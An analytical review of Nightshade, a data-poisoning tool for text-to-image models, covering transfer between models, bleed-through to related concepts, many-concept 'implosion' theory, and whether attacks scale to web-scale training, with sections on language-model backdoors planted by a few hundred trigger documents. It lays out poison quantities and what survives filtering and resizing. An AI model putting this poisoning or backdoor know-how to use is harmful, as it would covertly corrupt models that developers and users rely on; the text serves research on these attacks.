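Poison made with Stable Diffusion XL worked almost as well on the other models as on Stable Diffusion XL itself. Shan attributes this to it being the stronger model, with an extractor that picks up image features other models also use. The weakest combination was poison made with the small LD-CC and used against Stable Diffusion XL. A poisoner would therefore do best with the best open model available, and not having the company's own model may then make the poison only slightly less effective.

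How far this extends to commercial models is less clear. Three of the four are latent diffusion models with similar designs, so their extractors may have a lot in common. DeepFloyd, the fourth, generates pixels directly, without compressing the picture into latents. Nightshade is supposed to work by shifting the latents, so it isn't obvious why training on photos whose pixels still look like a dog should make DeepFloyd generate something else 90% of the time. Perhaps the perturbation leaves enough of the destination's structure in the pixels. Someone checking the group's account of the mechanism could start with this result.

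The group also tested whether the poison works on prompts more complex than "a photo of a dog". They wrote more than 300 prompts for each concept and generated five images from each, using a Stable Diffusion XL model trained on 200 poisoned images. Some prompts put the dog in an unusual place, such as the Amazon rainforest. Others asked for a view from behind, a painting in the style of Van Gogh or a blue dog. The success rate was between 89% and 91% for every type, almost the same as for the simple prompt. The attack also worked on very long prompts.

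The damage seems to be tied to the poisoned word, wherever it appears in a prompt. This is one of the more convincing results, because failure was quite possible. The poisoner selects captions that are almost entirely about the concept, so the model might have learned only to associate the phrase "a photo of a dog" with a cat. The poison would be of little use if it worked only on such phrases, because people who use image generators tend to write long, specific prompts.

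### Bleed-through to related concepts

Poisoning one concept also damages nearby concepts, an effect the group calls bleed-through. To measure this on Stable Diffusion XL, they sorted about 2,000 other concepts by distance from the poisoned one, again using the distance between a text encoder's vectors for the two words. In the group's example, a model with a poisoned "dog" also produced wrong images for "puppy", "husky" and "wolf", which lie at distances between 1.9 and 6.2 from "dog".

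| Distance from the poisoned concept | Average number of concepts | Success at 100 poisoned images | At 200 | At 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the concept itself) | 1 | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Up to 3 | 5 | 76% | 94% | 96% |
| 3 to 6 | 13 | 69% | 79% | 88% |
| 6 to 9 | 52 | 22% | 36% | 55% |
| More than 9 | 1,929 | 5% | 5% | 6% |

With 100 poisoned images, the model generates incorrect images for about 18 untargeted concepts most of the time, and for another 52 about a fifth of the time. With 300, the effect extends further, and concepts at distances between 6 and 9 from the targeted concept fail more than half the time.

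The 1,929 concepts in the bottom row also serve as a control. They went through the same update as the poisoned concept, but the model failed on them in only 5 or 6% of pictures, no worse than a clean model. So the update itself didn't degrade the model overall, and the failures nearer the top of the table must come from the poison. Damaging a model more generally requires attacks on many concepts at once.

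Poisoning bleeds through to related concepts because the text encoder gives words like "dog" and "puppy" similar vectors. Training that changes how the denoiser responds to one will also change how it responds to the other.

A company therefore could not repair a poisoned "dog" simply by having software replace the word in every prompt with a phrase such as "big puppy" before it reaches the model. A substitute has to be close enough in meaning to produce a dog, and the poison also damages words that close. Words beyond a distance of 9 are undamaged, but they refer to something else.

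Bleed-through means that owners who poison pictures tagged "dog", "puppy" and "husky" may be helping one another, provided that their poison has the same target concept. The group's tests don't cover poison with different target concepts.

Poisoning a style affects related prompts more than their distance from it would suggest. The group poisoned "fantasy art" in Stable Diffusion XL with 200 images and then tried prompts that didn't mention it. "A dragon", "a castle in the Lord of the Rings" and "a painting by Michael Whelan", a well-known fantasy and science-fiction painter, came out wrong, while "a chair", "a castle" and "a painting by Van Gogh" were fine.

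"A dragon" and "fantasy art" are far apart in the text encoder because one is a creature and the other a genre, so similar vectors can't fully explain why the poison spreads between them. Shan says only that the two are related in many contexts. Presumably the model learned what dragons and Whelan's paintings look like mostly from fantasy art, and the poison disturbed weights that all three share. The published evidence for this kind of spread is weaker than the evidence for synonyms because it consists of example pictures, without a table of success rates.

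If the effect is real, other people's poisoned pictures in the same genre might give some protection to a painter whose name people often type into prompts. The painter would have no say in this, and some artists might not want a popular model to associate their name with the wrong kind of picture.

Outside researchers have seen a similar spread with a different attack. In *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models* (2025), Wu, Yu and colleagues poisoned models so that harmless prompts, such as "a photo of a cat", would produce unsafe images. The poisoning also affected prompts they hadn't targeted, and they identified conceptual similarity as an important factor. They considered this spread a drawback because it makes a secret attack easier to notice. A company might likewise notice a Nightshade attack sooner if 20 concepts fail instead of one.

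### Whether anyone has repeated the tests

Apart from that parallel, all of these results come from Nightshade's developers. That isn't a reason to dismiss them, since the group compared its method with a simpler attack, used both a classifier and human raters, and attacked 121 concepts rather than a few favorable ones. It also trained models from scratch, which according to Shan no earlier study of poisoning in diffusion models had done. But the developers chose the size of the update, the source of the clean images and the definition of success, and the headline number depends on all three.

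No outside team appears to have published a replication of the single-concept results, or a failed attempt at one, although the paper has been public for three years and the research code is available. Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle, since many university laboratories can afford eight days on one GPU.

The outside studies of Nightshade have not tested what it does to a model that trains on the altered pictures. Martin and colleagues conclude that the perturbations cause "feature-level deformation rather than semantic dislocation", whereas Nightshade is meant to make a model draw, for example, cats when asked for dogs. Their conclusion doesn't contradict the group's training results, because they examined features of the detector LightShed and did not train an image generator. The LightShed project page reports on finding and removing the poison.

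There is also no published test of Nightshade on the image generators of 2025 or 2026. The August 2025 dissertation reports tests on the same four models as the original paper, and the newest of them, Stable Diffusion XL, came out in 2023. *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling* (Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025), from the same laboratory, tested a newer model, the 12-billion-parameter FLUX, as well as Stable Diffusion XL, with 5,000 training steps for each.

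But that study tests a different attack. Companies now often caption their training images with vision-language models, which describe images in words. The researchers alter a picture so that the captioning model describes it wrongly, and the image generator then receives the picture with a false caption. This is closer to dirty-label poison than to Nightshade, so the study doesn't show whether 100 Nightshade images would affect FLUX.

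Many newer models have new feature extractors, and poison tuned to an older extractor would have to transfer to them. The success rates of 72 to 90% between the four older models are a reason to expect some transfer, but not enough to predict how much.

Captions have also become longer. Instead of "a photo of a dog", a vision-language model might write three sentences describing the dog, its collar, the lawn and the evening light. That could spread the poison's effect over many words and leave less of it on "dog". But the captions of clean dog photos would also become longer, so the poison might keep its advantage over the clean photos. The group tested one older captioning tool as a possible defense, but nobody has published a test of Nightshade with the long captions that current models train on.

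## Theory and tests of poisoning many concepts at once

The Chicago group also poisoned 250 concepts in a single model, Stable Diffusion XL, using 100 Nightshade images for each. The model got worse at drawing nearly everything, including concepts the group hadn't poisoned. Its alignment score, which measures how well pictures match their prompts, fell from 0.33 to 0.24. Its FID, which measures how much the pictures differ from real photos, rose from 15.0 to 39.6.

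Two attacks at once do not cause general damage to the model, which appears only when there are many more. When researchers poisoned one model to turn "dog" into "cat" and "fantasy art" into "impressionism", with 100 images for each, a prompt that mentioned both dogs and fantasy art produced a cat in a roughly impressionist style.

### How bad the scores are

To calculate both scores, the group generated 20,000 images from the captions in MSCOCO, a public collection of captioned photos. The alignment score is the average similarity between CLIP's vectors for an image and for its prompt. FID compares the generated images with real ones as two whole sets. Software runs both sets through an image-recognition network, then summarizes the network's outputs for each set by their average μ and their covariance Σ, which records how the outputs vary together. FID is

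‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. Two sets with the same average and covariance score 0.

For comparison, the group included AttnGAN, an image generator from 2017, and a model that outputs random noise.

| Model | Alignment score (higher is better) | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean Stable Diffusion XL | 0.33 | 15.0 |
| 100 concepts poisoned | 0.27 | 28.5 |
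| 250 concepts poisoned | 0.24 | 39.6 |
| 500 concepts poisoned | 0.21 | 47.4 |
| AttnGAN | 0.26 | 35.5 |
| Random noise | 0.20 | 49.4 |

CLIP assigns some similarity to almost any pair of image and text, and even noise scores 0.20, so the meaningful range for this model is 0.20 to 0.33. Poisoning 250 concepts lowered the score by about 70% of that range, and poisoning 500 lowered it by more than 90%. FID worsened in much the same proportion. However, an FID of 49.4 is surprisingly low for pure noise, which usually scores in the hundreds, so the alignment score is the safer guide to how close the model came to producing noise.

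The group's example pictures are for the prompts "a person", "a painting" and "seashell", none of which it had targeted. The pictures are noticeably worse when 250 concepts are poisoned, and at 500 to 1,000 they look like random noise. LD-CC, the model the group trained from scratch, suffered similar damage at 500 concepts.

### A theory of the failure

The group's tentative explanation was that image generators first form coarse features, such as those of a medium-sized animal, and later refine them into a dog, so poison aimed at one concept may slightly disturb coarse features that many concepts share. It also suspected that so many mismatched pairs make it harder for the cross-attention layers to learn which words go with which images.

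*Understanding Implosion in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2024) developed the second idea into a theory of "model implosion". Four of the five authors had worked on Nightshade, so this is not an independent check.

The theory treats learning in the cross-attention layers as a matching problem between two graphs. Each point in the first graph is a text, with stronger links between more similar texts. The second graph has the same structure for images. The model has to learn which image point belongs with each text point. The captioned training images supply some of the matches, and the model infers the rest from them.

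Two kinds of clue help match images to texts. One is a rough estimate, made before any training, of which images suit which texts. The other is the layout of the graphs. Pictures of dogs lie close to pictures of wolves, so captions about dogs should lie close to captions about wolves. A dirty-label pair, such as a cat captioned "dog", conflicts with both clues because the image doesn't suit the text and their neighbors in the graphs don't match.

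Ding and colleagues measure the total conflict in a training set of N pairs as its alignment difficulty,

(w/N) Σᵢ D(xᵢ, yᵢ) + ((1 − w)/N²) Σᵢ,ₖ |D(xᵢ, xₖ) − D(yᵢ, yₖ)|

where xᵢ is an image, yᵢ is its caption and D is the distance between two CLIP vectors, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The first sum gives the feature term, which is the average mismatch between images and their own captions. The second gives the structure term. It takes every two pairs in the data and asks whether the images are as far apart as the captions. The weight w is 0.8, a value that worked well in earlier research on matching graphs. The researchers also tried 0.5, and difficulty still rose with the number of poisoned concepts.

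In continued training, they calculate the difficulty of the new data alone. Only the new data alter the weights during the update, and the original training set is so much larger that including it would hide any change in difficulty.

For a clean update of 50,000 images, the feature term was 0.514 and the structure term was 0.149, giving a weighted total of 0.8 × 0.514 + 0.2 × 0.149 = 0.44. With dirty-label poison for 500 concepts, the feature term rose to 0.703 and the structure term fell slightly to 0.144, giving a total of 0.59. The whole increase came from the feature term, which measures the average mismatch between images and captions.

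### What is proved and what is conjectured

Ding and colleagues prove that, for a suitable choice of poison, alignment difficulty rises with the number of poisoned concepts. In their general model, all points in a graph are equally likely and each image has exactly one matching text. For the proof, they also assume that every concept has the same number n of clean images, that the poisoner replaces m of them, and that each poisoned concept has a different destination. They reduce every distance to 0 or 1, so two dogs are at distance 0, while a dog is at distance 1 from both a wolf and a toaster.

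Under these assumptions clean data have a difficulty of 0, and poisoning K concepts raises it to at least

K · [w·m/N + 4(1 − w)·m(n − m)/N²]

The total grows with K, but K·m/N, which appears in the first part, is the share of the training data that is poison. Each new concept adds another m mismatched pairs, so a measure of mismatch has to go up. The theorem is correct, but it would be more informative if it compared spreading a fixed amount of poison over few concepts with spreading it over many.

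The second part of the formula allows that comparison, and the effect is tiny. With 1,000 equally common concepts and 40% poison, the first part is 0.32, while the second can't exceed about 0.0003 however the poison is spread. By the theory's measure, then, the number of concepts matters almost entirely because it increases the amount of poison.

Ding and colleagues conjecture that difficult training data leads to broken pictures because, beyond some level of difficulty, no practical model can learn all the associations in the data. The model would then settle on a weighted average of the images tied to each word, and an average of dogs, cats and toasters may not resemble anything. They can't say where that level lies, and expect it to vary between models.

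Cross-attention maps give this idea some support. Maps from a lightly poisoned model still showed a clear object, but as the number of poisoned concepts rose from 100 to 500, the maps for "seashell" and "balloon", which were not poisoned, became scattered noise. When a prompt named two objects, such as a book under a clock, the maps for both words became similar, as if the model could no longer distinguish the objects.

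That fits a failure in the connection between words and images, but it doesn't establish that averaging is the cause. Diffusion models can usually learn that one word has several appearances and generate a different one each time. It remains unexplained why they would blend the alternatives when many concepts are poisoned but not when only one is.

### The tests

For each test, Ding and colleagues updated an already trained model with 50,000 captioned images from LAION-Aesthetics. They picked the poisoned concepts at random from 500 common nouns, assigned each a random destination concept and used 40 poisoned images per poisoned concept. They then generated five images for each of 1,000 nouns, including 500 they never poisoned.

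Their main measure, model utility, is the share of pictures that match the prompt and look good. A picture counts as a match if its CLIP score is above 0.236, as it is for about 90% of pictures from clean Stable Diffusion 1.5. It counts as looking good if a separate CLIP-based aesthetics score is above 6.5.

| Model and type of poison | Clean | 100 concepts | 250 concepts | 500 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
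| Stable Diffusion 1.5, dirty-label | 0.884 | 0.576 | 0.416 | 0.356 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, clean-label | 0.884 | 0.663 | 0.552 | 0.473 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, dirty-label | 0.891 | 0.181 | 0.170 | 0.116 |
| Stable Diffusion XL, dirty-label | 0.877 | 0.495 | 0.456 | 0.384 |
| Trained from scratch, dirty-label | 0.728 | 0.522 | 0.468 | 0.478 |

Every model suffered badly. Stable Diffusion XL lost 0.38 of its utility to the first 100 concepts and only another 0.11 to the next 400, and the model trained from scratch got no worse between 250 and 500. This looks different from an "implosion", which suggests a sudden collapse past some threshold. At 500 concepts, more than a third of Stable Diffusion XL's pictures still passed both checks, whereas output in the earlier Nightshade test was close to noise at that number. The earlier test used 100 images per concept, which may explain the difference.

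Only one row of the table uses clean-label poison, the kind that Nightshade produces. Most of the study's published evidence on poisoning many concepts, including all of it for Stable Diffusion XL, therefore comes from dirty-label poison, which an inspector could spot. Clean-label poison for 250 concepts hurt Stable Diffusion 1.5 only slightly more than dirty-label poison for 100.

The clean-label row also shows a weakness in alignment difficulty as a predictor. Clean-label poison for 500 concepts and dirty-label poison for 100 gave nearly equal difficulties (0.465 and 0.470), but the clean-label model had a utility of 0.473 and the dirty-label model 0.576. This is probably because the researchers measure distance with CLIP, whose output Nightshade's alterations hardly change, so the measure understates how hard the data are for the model.

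Difficulty also doesn't explain why some models are more fragile. The same data left Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a utility of 0.576 and Stable Diffusion 2.1 with 0.181. Many of the pictures from 2.1 were a single block of color, yet 85% of its output at 100 concepts still passed the CLIP check, which is a good reason not to rely on CLIP alone. Ding and colleagues suspect that version 2.1's decoder, which its developers had tuned on high-quality images, can't turn the unusual latents from a damaged model into meaningful pictures.

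### How much of the data was poison

Ding and colleagues describe 40 poisoned images per concept as a very weak attack. That is true for each concept, but poisoning 100 concepts this way takes 4,000 images, or 8% of an update of 50,000. The share is 20% for 250 concepts and 40% for 500. The shares seem to have been the same for the model trained from scratch. They mention 40 images per concept there too, but their formula gives 120 for a training set of 150,000, and the reported difficulty values fit 120.

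The Nightshade test involved similar shares. The update contained either 100,000 or 50,000 clean images, so there are two possible figures for each row.

| Concepts poisoned | Poisoned images | Share if 100,000 clean images | Share if 50,000 clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 9% | 17% |
| 250 | 25,000 | 20% | 33% |
| 500 | 50,000 | 33% | 50% |

In the single-concept tests, 100 poison images were at most 0.2% of the update. The 250-concept attack poisoned at least about 20% of the training data, which is as much as older attacks needed to lower a classifier's overall accuracy. Concept sparsity gives the poisoner a large advantage when attacking one word, but in these updates that advantage mostly disappears when the target is the whole model.

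The exception is LD-CC, which trained on 1 million clean images. If each of the 500 concepts again had 100 poisoned images, the poison made up only about 5% of its data. This may be the most encouraging many-concept result for owners, and it is worth repeating with a larger training set.

Small amounts of mismatch can be harmless or even helpful. *Slight Corruption in Pre-training Data Makes Better Diffusion Models* (2024) found that slightly corrupting the labels or captions in the initial training data improved the quality and diversity of a model's images. The tests used ImageNet, a collection of labeled photos, and Conceptual Captions, the source of LD-CC's data. Web-scraped datasets already contain many wrong captions despite heavy filtering, and the models trained on them work well. The damage from poison at 8% therefore may not shrink in proportion at lower shares, and could vanish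 or even turn into a small benefit.

### Whether the number of concepts matters

In the main tests, the number of concepts and the share of poison always rise together, so either could be causing the damage. The feature term of alignment difficulty tracks the share almost perfectly, with each percentage point of dirty-label poison adding about 0.0047 to the term whether the poison covers 100, 250 or 500 concepts. The researchers report a strong correlation between alignment difficulty and damage, but this is hard to distinguish from a correlation between the share of poison and damage.

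Another of their tests supports the same conclusion. They poisoned 500 less common nouns, ranked between about 1,500th and 2,000th by frequency, and compared the result with poisoning the 500 most common nouns. On nouns that neither attack had touched, the model's utility was 0.392 after the first attack and 0.375 after the second. Both attacks used the same share of poison and did nearly the same damage.

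Some evidence also suggests that spreading poison across many concepts does extra harm. In a test on ImageNet, Ding and colleagues updated a model with 5,000 images from 100 classes and mislabeled every image in the classes they poisoned. When they poisoned 10 classes, or 10% of the data, accuracy on the clean classes fell only from 73.5% to 72.4%. In the main test on Stable Diffusion 1.5, 8% poison spread over 100 concepts cut accuracy on clean concepts from 90% to 66%. The two tests used different models, data and measures of accuracy, so this comparison is only suggestive.

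With CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, the model did not implode even when every class was affected and poison made up 37.5% of the data. The researchers attribute this to how few associations the model had to learn. Accuracy on the clean classes varied too much for the result to be strong evidence.

The claim that the number of concepts causes implosion is plausible but unproven, because no one seems to have published a direct test. Such a test would be simple. Researchers could run the same update twice with 4,000 poisoned images each time, first with 400 images for each of 10 concepts and then with 40 for each of 100.

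If the number does matter, ordinary bleed-through may largely explain why. In the single-concept tests, each attack badly damaged about 18 of roughly 2,000 other concepts and did milder harm to another 52. If a poisoner attacks 250 of those 2,000 at random, the average concept has about two poisoned concepts among its close neighbors and six or seven more at a moderate distance. Few concepts would escape damage, and the attacks on a concept's neighbors would shift it toward different targets.

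Ding and colleagues chose "seashell" and "balloon" as examples partly because they are unrelated to any poisoned concept. But their cutoff for "unrelated" is a distance of 4.8, and bleed-through reaches well beyond that, so the examples don't rule out bleed-through as a simpler explanation.

### Work by other groups

Researchers outside Chicago have since studied the same failure in models with backdoors. In *Awakening the Hydra*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) consider open models that many people modify and share in turn, each adding hidden associations without knowing about the others'. They attribute implosion to conflicts between these additions, which pull the same words towards incompatible images and make the attention for different words overlap.

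They included an adapted version of Nightshade among their comparisons. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, it reduced the share of ordinary prompts that produced correct pictures from 96% to 81% with 50 altered concepts and to 57% with 500. This independently supports the basic finding that damage spreads as more concepts are altered. FID stayed between 20 and 22, only slightly worse than the clean model's 18.7, so the incorrect pictures had not degraded into noise.

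The test was not a replication, because eight simulated attackers trained the model one after another, whereas owners can only post images for a company to find. The results table also lists identical figures for one of the other methods on three datasets, which looks like a copying error and is a reason for some caution.

Wang and colleagues also added 500 associations to a model with little harm to ordinary prompts by designing the additions to avoid conflict. A large number of new associations is therefore not enough to break a model. Unlike Nightshade, though, those additions relied on rare trigger words and did not contradict what the model had learned about common ones.

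### What this means for owners who act separately

Owners can cause general damage without agreeing on which concept to attack. In their tests, Ding and colleagues randomly chose both the concepts to poison and the concepts to replace them with, and rarer nouns worked about as well as common ones. One artist could poison "dragon" while another poisoned "teapot", and both would add to the overall damage.

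Every poisoned concept in the tests had the same number of images and a single destination concept. Artists, however, would probably produce thousands of poisoned images of women and dragons and very few of teapots, and different programs or settings might link the same word to different destinations. Nobody has tested such a mixture, but the explanation by Wang and colleagues suggests that conflicting destinations could make general damage worse, even though they weaken the attack on each word.

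The larger obstacle is the number of poisoned images needed. Poisoning 8% of a 50,000-image update took 4,000 images, and if the effect depends on the share, a larger update needs proportionally more. Having more owners take part helps only if the amount of poison they post grows faster than the amount of clean data companies collect.

An owner who joins a campaign to poison many concepts also gives up most of the control that the single-concept attack offers. When Ding and colleagues used 1% of an update to poison one concept, the model drew that concept correctly 12% of the time and other concepts 83% of the time. With dirty-label poison for 100 concepts at 40 images each, it drew the poisoned concepts correctly 64% of the time and the others 66%. With clean-label poison, it drew the poisoned concepts correctly 81% of the time and the others 72%. An artist who poisoned "dragon" in such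 a campaign would help degrade the model in general, with no particular effect on dragons.

General damage is also much easier for a company to notice. A model that draws cats when asked for a dog might pass a quick check before release, but one that fails on a third of ordinary prompts almost certainly would not. The company would also still have the previous version.

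## What the laboratory results imply for web-scale training

The largest Nightshade test that trained a model from scratch used 1 million captioned images, and the tests that updated already trained models used 50,000 or 100,000. Companies train on hundreds of millions of images or more, and no one seems to have published a test of Nightshade at that scale, probably because of the cost. Any figure for a commercial model is therefore extrapolated from smaller tests.

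### Extending the 2% rule to 600 million images

When Shan and colleagues trained models from scratch, a successful attack needed about 2% as many poisoned images as there were clean images of the concept and closely related concepts. The table applies that ratio to the ten popular prompt words whose frequency they measured in LAION-Aesthetic. The last two columns are calculations, not test results.

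| Concept | Share of captions with the concept or a related one | Related clean images in 600 million | Poisoned images needed at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| alien | 0.012% | 72,000 | 1,400 |
| anime | 0.036% | 216,000 | 4,300 |
| fantasy | 0.047% | 282,000 | 5,600 |
| dragon | 0.104% | 624,000 | 12,500 |
| palette | 0.38% | 2.3 million | 46,000 |
| face | 0.85% | 5.1 million | 102,000 |
| neon | 0.93% | 5.6 million | 112,000 |
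| sculpture | 0.98% | 5.9 million | 118,000 |
| night | 1.69% | 10.1 million | 203,000 |
| portrait | 3.28% | 19.7 million | 394,000 |

A small group of artists could produce the 1,400 pictures needed to corrupt "alien". Corrupting "dragon" would take more than 400 illustrators with 30 dragon pictures each, and "portrait" would take about 13,000 people with 30 portraits each. Words that seem equally rare can need very different amounts of poison. "Sculpture" appears in fewer captions than "dragon" but needs about nine times as much, because so many other captions contain related terms.

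Some descriptions of LAION-Aesthetic give its size as 120 million images instead of 600 million because they refer to a different version. *LAION-Aesthetics* (Schuhmann, 2022) reports that version 1 included a subset of 120 million images, and that version 2 has 600 million images that a scoring model rated 5 or higher out of 10. The developers of Stable Diffusion trained its first version on the 600 million. With 120 million images and the same mix of captions, every number in the last column would be a fifth as large.

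Of the ten concepts, only "alien" falls within the range where the group tested the 2% ratio, and "portrait" is almost 200 times beyond it.

There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that the ratio holds for larger models. A diffusion model that learned its training data perfectly would reproduce the proportions in the data. If 2% of the pictures captioned "dog" had the latents of cats, it would draw a cat for about 2% of dog prompts. In the laboratory, poison at roughly that level made more than 90% of the pictures wrong. The model must therefore have been far from learning the true proportions, presumably because a hundred very similar examples are easier to learn than thousands of varied ones. Companies train larger models for longer, and if those models get closer to the true proportions, corrupting a concept could take much more than 2% poison. No one has tested this, and it is one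 of the main uncertainties about Nightshade at scale.

### Small updates and large ones

The numbers look much better for owners when a company updates an existing model, because the poisoned images then compete mainly with the new images. If the captions in a 100,000-image update have the same mix of concepts as LAION-Aesthetic, only about 104 images relate to "dragon", so 100 poisoned images would nearly equal them in number. The same update would have 12 images related to "alien" and 3,280 to "portrait".

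The 2% ratio can't apply to such small numbers. If it did, two poisoned pictures could corrupt "dragon", which is hard to believe. A model probably has to train on some minimum number of poisoned images before the concept is corrupted, however few clean ones there are.

For larger updates, estimates of how many poisoned images are needed differ widely. An update of 10 million images would have about 10,400 related to "dragon". A poisoner would need about 200 images if 2% of that number is enough, but about 10,000 if the poison has to match the clean images nearly one for one, as it did in the small update. The published tests aren't enough to determine which estimate is closer.

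### Why 250 documents are enough to poison a language model

A result from language models suggests much better prospects for poisoners. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) reported that 250 documents could plant a backdoor in a language model regardless of how much clean text it trained on. The models ranged from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and the larger ones were given proportionally more text, so the largest trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

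Each poisoned document started with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random word fragments. The trained models wrote gibberish after the trigger phrase and normal text otherwise. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on models of every size, although those 250 made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

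The text result probably doesn't mean that a few hundred Nightshade pictures could corrupt "dog" in a model trained on billions of images. The trigger phrase appeared in none of the clean text, so the poisoned documents were the model's only examples of what comes after it, however much clean text was added. The word "dog" appears in about 600,000 captions in LAION-Aesthetic, most of them presumably attached to pictures of real dogs. With 250 poisoned pictures, there would be one for every 2,400 of those captions, and a dataset ten times as large would probably have about ten times as many dogs.

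*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) provides more direct evidence that clean data without the trigger doesn't dilute a backdoor. The researchers fine-tuned language models on poisoned examples with a trigger, and in some runs added 30,000 clean examples without one. The clean examples removed the bad behavior from prompts that lacked the trigger. On prompts that had it, the behavior remained, and with 6,000 poisoned examples it became more common. For Nightshade, the equivalent of this clean data would be pictures of chairs and mountains. Clean pictures of dogs would be the equivalent of clean examples with the trigger, which this experiment didn't add.

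Models that work with images can also be vulnerable to small numbers of poisoned examples if the attack uses a trigger. In *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025), 50 to 75 poisoned samples were enough to plant a backdoor in a CLIP model trained on Conceptual Captions, a dataset the Chicago group also used. The attack put its target among the model's top five results more than 80% of the time.

*Silent Branding Attack* (2025) shows that poisoning a model can be much harder without a trigger. The researchers tried to make Stable Diffusion XL add a logo to its pictures whatever the prompt, and their main tests used training data that was 25% to 100% poisoned. A low share of poisoned images was enough when they added a phrase such as "4K, high quality" to those images' captions, or put the logo only on pictures of backpacks.

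For image generators, the closest thing to a rare trigger in ordinary data may be the name of a little-known person or artist. In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) estimated how many images of a person or of an artist's work Stable Diffusion must be trained on before it can imitate them. They estimated that testing this directly, by training several models from scratch, would cost about $10 million for a single concept. Instead, they took hundreds of names that appear in the training data with different frequencies and looked for the frequency at which the model's imitations suddenly improve.

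The thresholds ranged from 112 to 527 images in models trained on 2.3 billion or 5.85 billion captioned images. So a few hundred pictures among billions can teach a model what a name means if little else in the data links that name to something different. The thresholds were higher for the model trained on the larger dataset, rising from 364 to 527 for celebrities and from 112 to 185 for classical art styles. Verma and colleagues suspect that this model's different text encoder was the cause, but their method can't rule out the dataset's size.

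Nightshade may therefore scale best for rare names, such as an invented character or an artist with a small following. But protection is often least necessary for these names, because a model probably can't imitate an artist if it has trained on fewer than about 100 of their pictures. Van Gogh's style, which people do request, has about 213,000 images in the data. Two percent of that is about 4,300 images, before counting related styles.

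The language-model study is still useful for thinking about the minimum number of poisoned images. In one set of tests, Souly and colleagues found that the attack needed more poisoned samples in total when each training batch contained more of them. They suspect that poisoned samples have to appear in a certain number of separate training steps. If the same is true of image generators, large training sets help the poisoner in one respect, because a few hundred poisoned images scattered among 600 million will nearly all fall into different batches.

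They also found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. They tested only simple behaviors and did not establish whether more complex ones need more poisoned data.

### Damage to the whole model

General damage looks less likely. The 25,000 images that poisoned 250 concepts in Stable Diffusion XL made up at least 20% of the data used to update the model. In a training set of 600 million images, they would make up 0.004%, a share about 5,000 times smaller.

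How much damage would remain depends on how damage falls with the share of poison. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied this question in language models. They corrupted different shares of the training text and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The loss roughly followed a power law,

Δ ≈ C·εᵃ

where Δ is the relative increase in perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text), ε is the poisoned share and C is a constant. The exponent a was not a whole number, and it varied with the size of the model and the length of training.

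A proof shows that the exponent a should usually be 2 if the training objective changes smoothly with the share of poison, ε, and the clean model is at a well-defined optimum. Poison then shifts the model's parameters by an amount proportional to ε, and for small shifts the damage grows with the square of the shift. In a simplified model where rare, extreme examples provide much of the information, the exponent can be lower, and under some conditions it is less than 1.

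If damage is proportional to the poisoned share raised to the power a, making the share 5,000 times smaller reduces the damage 25 million-fold when a is 2, but only about 70-fold when a is one half. Applying this to image generators is speculative, and even a 70-fold reduction would probably leave damage too small to notice. In the updates by Ding and colleagues, the smallest share that caused serious damage was 8%. Poisoners would need 48 million images to reach that share of a 600-million-image set.

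### What happens to an image between posting and training

All of these figures count poisoned images that are in the training set and still have their poisoning effect. A crawler has to find an image before it can enter the training set. Shan and colleagues do not estimate how often that happens, and the rate presumably differs a great deal between a busy art platform and a personal portfolio site.

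LAION distributes a list of web addresses, not images. Schuhmann described LAION-Aesthetic in August 2022, and the Nightshade app came out in January 2024, so the original list can't include pictures that artists later poisoned and posted at new addresses. But if an owner replaces the picture at a listed address with a poisoned version, anyone who downloads the dataset after that will pair the new file with the old caption, unless they check the file against a stored fingerprint of the original.

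Image addresses also stop working. When Verma and colleagues downloaded images from the LAION collections, they could retrieve 74% on average. This loss should affect clean and poisoned images about equally, leaving the ratio between them unchanged. Poisoning becomes less effective when poisoned images are lost at a higher rate than clean ones.

The same reasoning applies to quality filters. Schuhmann started with 2.37 billion images that had English captions, and the scoring model's cutoffs removed many of them.

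| Minimum score | Images left | Share of the 2.37 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 1.2 billion | 51% |
| 4.75 | 939 million | 40% |
| 5 | 600 million | 25% |
| 6 | 12 million | 0.5% |

If only about a quarter of poisoned dragon images pass the filter, getting 12,500 into the final set requires about 49,000 in the original collection. Artists' images may pass more often, because the filter favors attractive pictures. Nightshade should have little effect on the filter's score, which depends on CLIP's output.

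A visible watermark may keep a poisoned picture out of the training set. For the 120-million-image subset, LAION, the nonprofit behind the collection, dropped any picture that its software rated at least 80% likely to have a watermark. An owner who follows the developers' advice and adds the watermark before running Nightshade protects the perturbation, but the filter may still drop the picture.

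Many dataset builders also remove duplicates, so an owner who posts one poisoned picture on ten sites may end up with a single copy in the data. Reposting therefore can't replace a large supply of different pictures, though it can raise the chance that a crawler finds at least one copy.

Resizing and recompression are more worrying for owners, because they can weaken the poison without making clean pictures less useful. In the laboratory, the group cropped each photo to the model's training size, 512 by 512 pixels, and only then added the perturbation. When a company shrinks a real illustration from, say, 2,048 pixels wide to 512, each new pixel combines about 16 old ones, and fine changes in opposite directions cancel out. JPEG compression also discards fine detail. Changes that are consistent over larger areas should survive better. The main published results do not include these steps,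 so they don't measure how much of the poison's strength survives them.

### Whether newer models have the same weakness

As Ding and colleagues explain, companies keep the feature extractor fixed while they train the rest of the model, so training on poisoned pictures doesn't teach the extractor to read them correctly. This helps the poisoner if the company's extractor is similar to the one the poisoner used.

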